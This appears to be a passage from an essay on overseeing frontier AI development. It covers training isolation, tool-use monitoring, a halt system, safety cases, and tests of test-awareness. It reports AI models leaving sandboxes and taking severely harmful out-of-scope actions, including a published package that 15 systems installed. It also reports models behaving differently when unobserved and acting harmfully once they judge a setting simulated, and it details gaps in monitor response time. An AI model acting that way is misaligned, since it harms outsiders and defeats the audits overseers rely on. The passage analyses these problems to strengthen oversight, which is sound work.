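During research, the most capable models now train with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation, which the company's strongest models continually attack to find weaknesses. Repeated testing matters because a changed setting can weaken a boundary that was previously sound. A test of the actual connection would probably have exposed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's exercises. However, the next model in training may be more capable than the models doing the testing, and could find weaknesses they missed.

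A model needs access to real files and services to be useful to staff, so once they start using it, OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and that it now monitors all internal use involving tools. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring research work took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

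OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output stops too. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and it addresses the September failure, since a broken shutdown mechanism should now stop the model instead of leaving it running.

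The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to intervene. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to examine it. A halt could therefore come about an hour after the first sign of trouble, and Control Room would account for about 1% of that delay. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a human decision in that case. In the September incident, an alert after 15 minutes and a working automatic stop would have ended the run in under 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

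The reviews are supposed to rest on written evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Engineers can predict much of a new aircraft's behavior from its design, whereas a more capable model may behave in ways its developers have never seen.

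### An institution as the approver

These procedures are also approval gates, and designing them involves the same choices as designing a permission prompt. The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with the prompts in Claude Code's manual mode.

| Choice | Permission prompt | OpenAI's procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The user | The company, through its reviews and its safety, security and research teams |
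| What needs approval | One command or edit | A change in what the model can reach or who can use it |
| What the approver sees | The command and perhaps the agent's explanation | Safety documentation, test results and monitoring records |
| What follows a refusal | The agent can propose something else | The model stays at its current stage, or the run stays paused until it meets the required standard |
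| What happens if nobody decides | The action waits | The model doesn't advance, and staff should pause a running job if they can't dismiss a serious alert in time |

A company makes far fewer of these decisions than a programmer answering approval prompts, so it can spend days on each one. It can also ask several people with different expertise, as Sandberg suggested when he proposed a committee of gatekeepers. But each approval covers much more than a single command. When a company gives a model to its staff, it allows whatever the model does with their files until someone notices a problem.

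The halt system is important to the design because it lets OpenAI withdraw wider access after approving it, which Yudkowsky's gatekeeper could not do. This makes a mistaken approval less harmful. But withdrawal can't undo what the model has already done outside the company. Halting Mythos 5 after it had published its package would not have removed the package from the 15 systems that installed it.

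The default also differs between starting work and continuing it. A model awaiting review needs approval before it gains access, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A running job continues unless a person or monitor objects, which is closer to level 6. The 30-minute rule brings running jobs closer to needing approval by treating an unresolved alert as an objection. Until software enforces the rule, it depends on tired people following it in the middle of the night. If most alerts are false, staff may start dismissing them as readily as users accept prompts.

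A company also has an interest in approving its own models. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, and it earns nothing from a model that stays in the laboratory, so it has a reason to approve, much like a shopper who wants an order to go through. The two pauses show that it will sometimes accept the cost, at least after a public incident. Outside scrutiny could help, and Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. But METR is investigating after the event, and the arrangement gives it no power to hold back a model.

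### When a model suspects a test

Any review before release depends on tests of how the model behaves. After the incidents, Anthropic built tests that measure whether a model stays within its limits when doing so means failing the task. One simulates the Mythos 5 incident with an exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In others, the model can't finish the task without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

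Of the models Anthropic tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox. In the recreated incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic was unsure how worrying the 30% rate is because it had doubts about the test. Such a percentage is also a poor guide to how a model will behave in situations its testers didn't think of. Anthropic's earlier tests had included nothing like the exercises that went wrong, and had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

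Test results are also harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic saw a sign of this when it questioned Mythos 5 about its incident. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 scenarios, a model mentions that it may be in a test. Only the other 50 show how it behaves when it doesn't mention this. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 50, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as about 6%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 50 without saying so, because models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions.

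A model that suspects its alignment is being checked has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks it is in a harmless simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure might therefore overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet, so a developer can't safely assume that a model will be able to tell a simulation from real use.

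UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. A model's ability to tell when it is being tested weakens the audits most. The laboratory can monitor the model doing real work only after giving it the access that the audit was supposed to justify.
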